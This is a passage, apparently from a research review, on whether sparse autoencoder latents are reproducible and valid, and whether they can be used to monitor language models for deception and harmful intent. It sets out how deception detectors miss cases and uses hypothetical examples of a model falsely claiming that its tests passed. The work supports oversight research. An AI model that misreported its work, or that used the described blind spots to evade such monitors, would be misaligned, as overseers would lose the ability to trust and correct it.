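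They then trained seven more SAEs. On average, about 35 percent of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so some latents might never reappear in another run. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents each shared only 30 percent of their latents. These figures are the same in the January 2025 preprint and the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference.

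Some of the latents without a counterpart were easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then tested how well the description predicted where the latent was active. Latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average. But one latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.865, where guessing would give 0.5, even though its cosine similarity to its partner in the other run was only about 0.10. A single run therefore probably misses some interpretable features that another run would find.

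Wider dictionaries have a smaller share of latents that return:

| Model | Latents | Share matched in another run |
|---|---|---|
| ORZ-7B | 15 | 93.3% |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 512 | 91.8% |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The first row comes from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), which used a tiny dictionary to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning. The Gemini rows come from Peng and colleagues, and the last two from Paulo and Belrose. Models and matching rules differ between papers, so the Gemini rows are the best evidence about width, although the widest Gemini dictionary also had twice as many active latents. In those rows, the number of matched latents rose with width, from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. A wider dictionary can therefore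 contain more reproducible latents even when they make up a smaller share of the total.

Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training increased the overlap between runs, while allowing more active latents reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier work used L1 penalties and smaller dictionaries, which helps explain why it found over 90 percent agreement on GPT-2.

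Song and colleagues found the opposite order, with TopK more consistent than L1. They measured consistency as the average cosine similarity after Hungarian matching, and TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M reached 0.80. This conflicts less with the figure of 42 percent than it seems to, because a high average can include many poorly matched latents. If 70 percent of latents had a cosine of 0.98 and the rest had 0.38, the average would also be 0.80. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of SAE, and their L1 dictionaries had more rarely active latents, which lower the average. Brzozowski and Chung mention differences in the number of dead latents, which are never active, as another possible reason for the disagreement.

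### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's decoder direction. The average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of runs. This test is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it doesn't require the encoder directions to match.

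The average hides a split between latents that return almost every time and a smaller group that almost never do. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. They compared several types of SAE:

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
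| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Choosing the most stable dictionary could be a mistake. Among the TopK SAEs, those with fewer active latents are more stable, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too few active latents make an SAE mix correlated features. Two runs might then learn similar latents because they mix the features in the same way.

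Unstable latents seem to matter less on ordinary text. Their descriptions mention substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable latents, which more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles. Gerasimov and colleagues also removed groups of latents by setting them to zero, taking out four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the unstable ones barely changed the reconstruction or GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones worsened both much more.

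As a control, they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable, although automatic descriptions of them could still score well. This is good evidence that stability depends on structure the model has learned, and that a high-scoring description is not enough to show such structure.

### The same space with different axes

An unstable latent may be noise, or it may be one of several equally good ways to describe something that every run finds. Gerasimov and colleagues favour the second explanation for many unstable latents. The main directions spanned by the unstable latents of one run also described those of other runs well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one run worked about as well on another.

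However, the shared region is large, with an effective dimension about 60 to 65 percent that of the full activation space, compared with about 80 percent for stable latents. Even a random direction would have about 60 percent of its squared length in a region that size, so some overlap between runs is unsurprising.

This resembles the rotation problem in factor analysis. The verbal and mathematical factors span the same plane as the general and contrast factors, so two analyses can find the same plane but different axes. Heavy tails can identify the axes when each one is a separate feature that is usually zero, but they may not help when a single feature needs more than one dimension.

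For example, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week around a loop, with neighbouring days close together. Moving an activation from the centre for Wednesday towards the centre for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, so the model seems to use this arrangement.

Suppose the loop is a circle in a plane, and an SAE has three latents for it, pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Any point on the circle is a combination of the two nearest latents with nonnegative strengths. A second run might learn directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, which would reconstruct every point just as well, also with two active latents. But each latent in one run is 60 degrees from the nearest latent in the other, a cosine of 0.5, so a researcher using the 0.7 rule would conclude that the two runs shared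 no latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and twenty lay in a single plane. The latents for the eighty reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time. So features that share a low-dimensional space can cause instability, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the instability in GPT-2 they cause.

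Paulo and Belrose give a different explanation, that the SAE's loss has many local minima and different runs settle into different ones. If so, better training methods could make the runs more consistent. But better training can't help when the latents are axes for a circle and many choices of axes are equally good. An overseer should then compare groups of latents rather than single ones, and may be able to read a target variable from the group in every run.

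### Pooling and anchoring

If different runs find different latents, researchers can combine the latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 directions that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on standard tests. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one.

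Another approach ties the dictionary to the data. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that repeated TopK runs on an image model had an average matched cosine of only about 0.5. They proposed requiring each direction to equal, or stay close to, a weighted average of real activations with no negative weights, and reported much better agreement between runs.

Brzozowski and Chung showed that this agreement came from the starting point. The method begins with the averages of clusters in the data, and the runs being compared used the same averages, so their dictionaries were identical before training began. The table gives the average distance between matched directions (one minus their cosine) after training:

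| SAE | Image model | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

Ordinary SAEs with the shared start agreed more closely across runs than archetypal SAEs did. When Brzozowski and Chung used different random starts on Pythia, the archetypal SAEs converged more slowly than ordinary ones. These tests covered only one class of images and one layer of a small language model, with no search for better settings. But they are enough to reject the original comparison as evidence that the constraint makes independent runs converge.

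Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so agreement between those SAEs may also overstate how reproducible their latents are.

*Aligned Training* (2026), by the same two researchers who criticised archetypal SAEs, proposes constraining the encoder instead. Keeping each latent's encoder direction aligned with its decoder direction increased agreement between seeds for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

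### Replacing the encoder

An ordinary SAE computes its latent values in one step, and training then adjusts the dictionary to suit those values, even when better ones exist. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConSDL, which replaces this step with sparse coding. For each activation, ConSDL searches for a small set of latents that reconstructs it well. It then recalculates the latents' values without the sparsity penalty, which would make them too small, and updates the dictionary. An additional penalty discourages latents that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

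On artificial data, ConSDL recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those with large dictionaries and very uneven feature frequencies, where ordinary SAEs did badly. Across two image models and two small language models, its average matched cosine between runs was 0.84. This was 17.6 percent above the average of six other methods, but only 1.9 percent above the best of them. Agreement on the latent values improved more, by 13.3 percent over the best alternative.

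This suggests that some instability comes from the encoder rather than from ambiguity in the data. But as with the iSAE, greater stability did little to help probes detect concepts named in advance. On Pythia-160M, probes using the five best latents scored 0.78 with ConSDL and 0.80 with TopK. The search also slows training, and Choi and colleagues haven't tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

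Their artificial data also give some support for using agreement between runs as a rough guide to accuracy. Across methods and settings, dictionaries that agreed more closely with each other tended to be closer to the truth, with a correlation of 0.90. Song and colleagues found an exception when they gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features. Its best 80 latents matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between two whole dictionaries was only 0.77 because the surplus latents differed between runs. Instability in part of a dictionary therefore doesn't mean that all of it is wrong.

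### Diminishing returns from more data

Researchers might hope that enough training data would make the dictionaries converge. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. With only 5 million, reconstruction was already close to that of the full run, and probes using a single latent did about as well. But the latents were still changing. The table shows the share that matched the full run on Gemma 2 2B, using the strict rule from Paulo and Belrose:

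| Training tokens | BatchTopK | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

So the diminishing returns are in reconstruction, and low reconstruction error is poor evidence that a dictionary's latents will come back when training is repeated. The experiment varied the amount of data rather than the seed, so it doesn't show how well two full runs would agree. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries. This would be extremely unlikely if the runs had started from independent initializations, so they probably shared one, and independent runs might agree less.

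More data may not remove the instability either. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens in the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 percent.

### Rare target variables

Latents that are rarely active tend to be less reproducible, which is a problem for an overseer looking for rare behaviour. Song and colleagues grouped the latents of a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M by how often they were active:

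| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine with match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| Above 26,700 | 33 | 0.96 |

The average latent in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would fall in one of the first two rows, and a latent for deceptive plans might be even rarer.

Frequency only partly explains which latents come back. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents usually had no counterpart in other runs and the most common ones usually did, but many latents without a counterpart were active more often than latents found in every run. In the GPT-2 experiments, unstable latents were not rare, as they were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average.

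The small effect of removing unstable latents from GPT-2 shouldn't reassure an overseer much. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this effect on general web text, where removing a latent for deceptive plans would barely change the average, even if that latent mattered greatly in the few cases where the model was deceiving someone.

A missing latent is also not good evidence that the model lacks the feature. If each run independently has a 30 percent chance of finding a latent for a particular kind of deception, one run would miss it 70 percent of the time, five would all miss it 17 percent of the time, and ten would all miss it 3 percent of the time. Pooling dictionaries from several runs therefore helps, but only if the overseer keeps the latents that rarely reappear. The pooled SAE for GPT-2 was designed to leave those latents out.

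Keeping them all would give an overseer a very large pool to search. In the nine Pythia runs, about 35 percent of each dictionary's 32,768 latents appeared in no other run, or roughly 100,000 latents in total.

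## Does a latent measure what its label says?

A latent can appear in every training run and still not track the property in its label. Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what its users think it measures. A vocabulary test used to measure honesty could be very reliable without being valid. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that psychologists don't know whether many of their popular measures are valid, and that without valid measures "even replicable results are uninformative".

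### Construct validity

A test is easy to validate when people can directly observe the property it measures. An employer can compare applicants' scores on a typing test with how fast they later type. Nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence in this way. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) treats the claim that a test measures such an unobservable property, or construct, as a theory that researchers support by testing its predictions. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, scores should rise before an exam, fall after effective treatment and agree with the nervous behaviour that observers record. Successful predictions of different kinds support the claim more than several similar ones. If a prediction fails, either the questionnaire or the theory of anxiety may be wrong.

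In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this into a routine check. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* describes this as one approach to establishing construct validity. Suppose researchers measure anxiety and anger, each by questionnaire and by friends' ratings. The two measures of anxiety should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than either correlates with the measures of anger (discriminant validity). If the anxiety questionnaire correlates 0.4 with friends' ratings of anxiety but 0.6 with the anger questionnaire, it may mostly measure how willing people are to report unpleasant feelings.

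A latent labelled "deception" should be active on texts that people independently judge to be deceptive, and inactive on texts that are merely false, fictional or hostile.

### The naming fallacy

The naming fallacy is assuming that a factor is the thing its label names. For example, scores on nearly all ability tests correlate positively, and Spearman's general factor accounts for much of this correlation. Many people have taken that factor to be a single mental power called general intelligence.

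Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that positive correlations between mental tests can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws equally on 50 of them chosen at random. Two tests will share about 25 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. A model with one factor and a loading of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 for every test fits these correlations well. But with ten tests, probably no single ability affects them all. The factor score might still predict school results, so it can be useful even if the factor's name is misleading.

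Names also lead readers to expect things that the loadings don't support. Psychologists have variously called the fifth Big Five factor "culture", "intellect" and "openness", which suggest quite different people.

### How latents get labels and scores

A large dictionary has too many latents to label by hand, so researchers use language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) describes a typical procedure. GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 of the texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description of what they share, which becomes the latent's label. A second instance of the model receives the label and 100 texts, 50 that activate the latent at various strengths and 50 random ones that don't. It predicts which texts activate the latent, and the label's score is the fraction it classifies correctly, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

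In one variant, fuzzing, the language model receives texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the latent. In another, simulation, it predicts the latent's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. Simulation is a more demanding test but takes a lot of compute.

These scores provide very little evidence about how often a latent is inactive when the concept is present. Suppose a latent activates on one text in a thousand, all of them deceptive, and misses an equal number of other deceptive texts. It misses half of all deception. But the test includes only 50 randomly sampled inactive texts, so about 95 percent of such tests would contain no missed case, and the label "deceptive statements" could get a perfect score.

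Random texts also make it easy to avoid false alarms. A latent that responds only to the word "lied" would probably score well under the label "deception", because few random texts contain either the word or any deception. A harder test would use honest texts that contain "lied" and deceptive texts that don't.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked directly for missed cases. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a latent, without any label, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. Among the latents they tested in a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million, 1,347 had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of at most 0.5, including 23 with a sensitivity of at most 0.2.

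Poor generated texts don't explain most of these failures. Human raters, who didn't know where each text came from, judged 79 percent of the generated texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of other texts that did activate it.

Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with width in every other type of SAE that Tian and colleagues tested, including the Matryoshka design. Absorption, which is also more common in wider dictionaries, probably explains part of the drop.

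These averages are probably too favourable for an overseer. Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents to get enough examples, and also excluded latents that needed a long context. These filters removed 79 percent of the latents in the widest dictionaries. The new texts are also modelled on the examples that activate the latent, not on the concept in its label. If a latent responds only to cheating at cards, all ten new texts will be about card cheats, so the latent could have a sensitivity of 1 even if its label is "deception".

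### Random networks and random directions

A good label score would mean more if latents from a model that had learned nothing scored badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each model's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model label 100 latents from each SAE.

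In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to about chance in a control where each token got new random numbers as its input every time it appeared. This suggests that random networks score high because they still turn the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word, and such a latent is easy to describe.

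Even then, the description can be wrong. One latent from a network with random weights was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. An overseer who saw only this label might wrongly think that the network represented power relations.

Token entropy does separate the two kinds of network. Let pₜ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. The entropy is

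H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

The entropy of the tokens a latent responds to is zero if it responds to only one and log 4 ≈ 1.39 if it responds equally to four. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents had both high entropy and good labels. In random networks, entropy stayed low, and latents with higher entropy tended to have worse labels. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that average label scores can't show that SAEs have found something in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing there. The stability of latents across seeds, which was low in a GPT-2 with random weights, may be a better sign of learned structure.

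Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They first tested four ordinary SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

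They then trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B under three restrictions. One kept each latent's direction within a cosine of 0.8 of its random starting direction, another fixed the directions completely, and another fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each latent is active. The table gives average results for BatchTopK SAEs over three seeds:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
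|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions near random start | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing concepts include a text's language and sentiment. Causal editing copies some latent values from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French.

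The paper's summary compares the fully trained SAE with the closest baseline on each measure, which makes the baselines look closer to it than they are. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across models and layers, the trained SAE did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

Label scores averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder directions stayed near their random start. The similar scores are not very surprising, because a label depends on when a latent is active and the second SAE's encoder was fully trained. When the encoder was fixed at random, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7, which suggests that training affects what latents respond to.

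The editing result is harder to explain away, because the score only fell to 0.681 when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine between a direction and its starting point from 0.8 to 0.95. The higher limit leaves much less room for learning, since it reduces the largest cosine a direction can have with a feature at right angles to its starting point from about 0.6 to about 0.3.

The probing result matters most when an overseer searches a dictionary for the latent that best detects deception. For almost any concept, tens of thousands of random directions will include some that correlate with it, and this correlation can persist in new texts of the same kind. The overseer should therefore compare the chosen latent with the best latent from an SAE with a random encoder, rather than with guessing.

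### Changing a latent and watching the output

Defenders of dictionaries can reply that labels don't have to rest on examples alone, because researchers can also intervene on latents, which psychologists can seldom do with factors. Cronbach and Meehl would have valued evidence from these interventions, especially if researchers predict the effect beforehand.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, made such predictions from weights alone. They multiplied each latent's direction by the matrix that turns a model's final activation into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The result is a list of tokens the latent should promote. In Gemma 2 9B, one latent's list includes "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma models had lists that met Liu and Deng's criteria for coherence.

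They then set coherent latents to zero in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and measured the logit of each latent's top token. For comparison, they suppressed another latent with a less coherent list that was active at the same position. Suppressing the coherent latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median logit change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the coherent latent and 0.02 to 0.13 for the other. A change of 0.8 more than doubles a token's odds or cuts them by more than half.

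This is good evidence that many latents affect the words their weights point to. It doesn't show that a latent for a more abstract property is correctly labelled, since a latent can promote the word "lie" without making the model lie.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran a broader test on latents associated with a single word. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and dictionary, suppressing these latents lowered the word's logit significantly more than suppressing other latents did. But the result depended on the dictionary. On Gemma 3 1B, the effect was significant in 18 of 25 layers with BatchTopK dictionaries and 9 of 26 with Gemma Scope.

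A significant effect also doesn't mean that the model needs the latent. The word's rank among possible next tokens, read from the same layer, stayed within twice its original value for 96 to 98 percent of the suppressed latents in the two Llama-based models and 62 to 71 percent in the Gemma 2 dictionaries. The Llama dictionaries came from a different project as well as a different model family, so either difference could explain the gap. An overseer who suppresses one latent and sees little change can't conclude that the model isn't using the property, because other latents may carry the same information.

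The choice of token can distort these tests too. Researchers usually measure a latent's effect at the token where it is most active, but *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) shows that this token often differs between dictionaries. Noël trained six SAEs from the same seed on Gemma 2 2B, changing one training choice in each. A given latent was most active on the same token in two dictionaries only 13.9 percent of the time.

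Noël separated the sources of variation with generalizability theory, which Cronbach helped develop for psychological measurement. When each dictionary was measured at its own strongest tokens, 7.6 percent of the variance in effects appeared to come from differences between dictionaries in what particular latents do. At shared tokens this share fell to about zero, and on Gemma 3 1B it fell from 11.9 to 2.4 percent. So some of the apparent differences in what a latent does come from measuring it at different tokens.

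Latents with better labels aren't reliably better for intervention either. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and steered the models by adding latents' directions to their activations. A language model judged whether the output expressed the intended concept, followed the instructions and remained fluent. The rank correlation between an SAE's average label score and its steering score was 0.30, so the SAE with the higher label score also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs.

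Wang and colleagues improved steering considerably by selecting latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. The size of this improvement had almost no correlation with label scores (−0.07). Labels may still be useful for oversight, because a latent that is poor for steering towards a property can still be good at detecting it.

Setting a latent to zero changes nothing on texts where it is already zero, so this intervention can't reveal texts that fit the label but don't activate the latent. It can show that the latent affects the model's output on texts where it is active, but researchers still need independently labelled texts to check whether the latent activates on the right texts.

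### A checklist for a latent labelled "deception"

A label needs a definition before anyone can test it. Templeton and colleagues warned that a model can represent lying without lying to anyone, so "deception" could mean that a text is about deception or that the model is deceiving its reader. An overseer usually wants to detect the second, which we can define as the model trying to give its reader a false belief. In the examples below, a model has run some software tests and is reporting to a user.

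| Text | Example | Latent should be |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lie | The model says that all tests passed, after seeing that two failed | Active |
| Misleading truth | Asked about failures, the model says only that 98 tests passed | Active |
| Unfamiliar form | The same lies in Korean or in a code comment | Active |
| Honest twin | The model says that all tests passed, after seeing that they did | Inactive |
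| Honest mistake | The model miscounts the tests | Inactive |
| Deception as a topic | The model summarises a fraud trial | Inactive |
| Requested fiction | The model writes dialogue for a character who lies | Inactive |
| Open refusal | The model says that it won't reveal a password | Inactive |

The direct lie and its honest counterpart use the same sentence, so a latent that responds only to wording can't distinguish them. People should label the texts before seeing which ones activate the latent, and the texts should include deceptions that don't resemble the latent's strongest examples. The overseer should report how many deceptive texts fail to activate the latent and how many honest ones activate it, and compare both numbers with the results for the best latent from an SAE with a random encoder.

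Suppression should then have a specific effect:

- On the deceptive texts that activate the latent, the model should become more likely to disclose the two failures.
- On the other texts, little should change. The model should still summarise the trial correctly, write a convincing liar and keep the password secret.
- Suppressing other latents of similar strength, at the same tokens, should have a smaller effect on honesty.

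If suppression makes the model disclose the failures but also ruins its summary of the trial, the latent may affect general competence or anything connected with lying. If nothing changes, the overseer should try suppressing groups of related latents before deciding the label is wrong. If the latent is active on the fraud trial but not on the false test report, a better label would be "text about deception", and the overseer shouldn't use the latent to monitor the model's honesty.

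## Do dictionaries capture deception and harmful intent?

An overseer who collects labelled texts to check whether a latent tracks deception could also train a linear probe on them. When people can label a variable, a dictionary helps detect it only if its latents do about as well as the probe, or still work on unfamiliar text where the probe fails. Researchers have compared the two on harmful intent, deception and more than a hundred other properties, and the probes have usually done better.

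Most of these studies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example, such as a lie, higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two honest statements score 0.5 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest statement, so the AUROC is 0.83.

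A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many cases if the overseer can tolerate only a few false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the runs that contained a falsification when its threshold was set to flag 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent when the threshold was set to flag 1 percent.

### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

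In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent, where a user asks a model for help with something harmful. A linear probe on the whole activation, often called a dense probe, can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. The team expected a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents to be less prone to this, and so to do better on unfamiliar prompts.

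The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The team added jailbreaks, instructions meant to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, to some of the harmful prompts. They also put harmful-looking text inside harmless requests, such as asking only for a word count. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks and different harmless requests, such as repeating the text in capitals. These shifted examples tested whether a probe had learned more than the quirks of its training data.

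The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the shifted ones. The best single latent from Gemma Scope couldn't fit the training set. Probes that combined about 20 latents could, and they were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the shifted prompts, which was the opposite of what the team had expected.

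One possible reason was that the Gemma Scope SAEs had learned from general text rather than from conversations with a chatbot. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and training new SAEs entirely on chat data gave much the same result. Smith and colleagues also expanded the SAE's training data with the prompts they had used to train the probes, but this made no significant difference. In this case, including more examples of a target variable in the training text was not enough to produce a latent for it.

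A few latents might do badly because the relevant information is spread over many latents, or because the SAE has lost it. To investigate, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, Dz + b, instead of on the original activation. With w as the probe's learned direction, its score (apart from a constant) is

w·(Dz + b) = Σᵢ (w·dᵢ)zᵢ + w·b

so it can use every active latent at once. On new prompts of the familiar kind, the AUROC was only 0.002 lower than with the original activations. On the shifted prompts it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned SAE. In other words, the dense probe ranked about one pair of shifted prompts in a thousand wrongly, and the reconstruction probe about one in twenty.

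Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the SAE discards relevant information. That is plausible, but the SAE could also have kept the information while the probe learned to rely on the wrong part of it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) describes a case like this in Llama 3.1 8B. A deception probe trained on role-playing scenarios had an AUROC of only 0.706 on false reports about insider trading. A probe trained on those reports scored 0.936, even though it was restricted to 100 principal components of the role-playing activations. Training a reconstruction probe on some of the shifted prompts would help show which explanation is right for harmful intent.

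Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why the probes with few latents did worse:

| Possible reason | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses | Even a perfect dictionary would do badly |
| The latents don't capture the model's concepts cleanly | Better training might help |
| Some of the necessary directions are missing from the dictionary | A more complete dictionary might help |
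| The dictionary has latents for accidental cues as well as for relevant concepts | Removing the latents for accidental cues might help |

They suspect a mixture of these. The second and third are plausible because researchers have found both absorption and missing latents in other dictionaries. The fourth probably explains less, since the team had already removed the accidental cues it noticed in the data. The first would be the most serious for overseers. The dense probe's success shows that some direction in the activations separates harmful from harmless prompts, but that direction may be a sum of many concepts that the model represents separately. A vague definition of harmful intent is a less likely explanation, because inconsistent labels should have made the dense probe perform worse too.

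### A hundred and thirteen other properties

Harmful intent may be an unrepresentative task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows from another. It used Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope for most experiments and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

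One study tested whether adding SAE probes to the methods already available would help researchers. For each task, the researchers trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations, picked the one with the best validation score and measured its AUROC on new examples. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the candidates. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

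An SAE might be more useful when labelled data are poor, because it has already learned its latents from a large amount of unlabelled text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested four such conditions:

| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | No average improvement |
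| Wrong labels | Up to 50 percent of labels reversed | No average improvement |
| Shifted test data | 8 tasks, some with translated text | Often worse than logistic regression |

Logistic regression, the comparison in the last row, is the usual way to train a linear probe.

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". One latent was labeled as responding to mentions of living rooms. Its AUROC was 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the test sentences were translated into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Some latents do respond in several languages, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. But an overseer who had tested a deception latent only in English would have no reason to trust it in French.

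Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that SAE probes were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology. Their probes used the highest value each latent reached anywhere in a prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the values at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest values on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes won on 19.6 percent of them, up from 2.2 percent.

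This comparison favoured the SAE, because its probes could now use the whole prompt and the ordinary ones couldn't. Giving an ordinary probe the highest value of each activation coordinate doesn't help much, since a single coordinate usually has no clear meaning. The team therefore trained a probe that learns which tokens to use. For activations h₁, h₂ and so on, its score is

Σₜ aₜ(hₜ·v), where aₜ = exp(hₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(hₛ·q)

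The learned vector q sets how much weight each token gets, and v is the direction the probe measures. With this probe available, the share of tasks where SAE probes won fell to 8.7 percent. Detecting biological misuse could be one of the few tasks where an SAE helps, but Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check because they didn't have the dataset.

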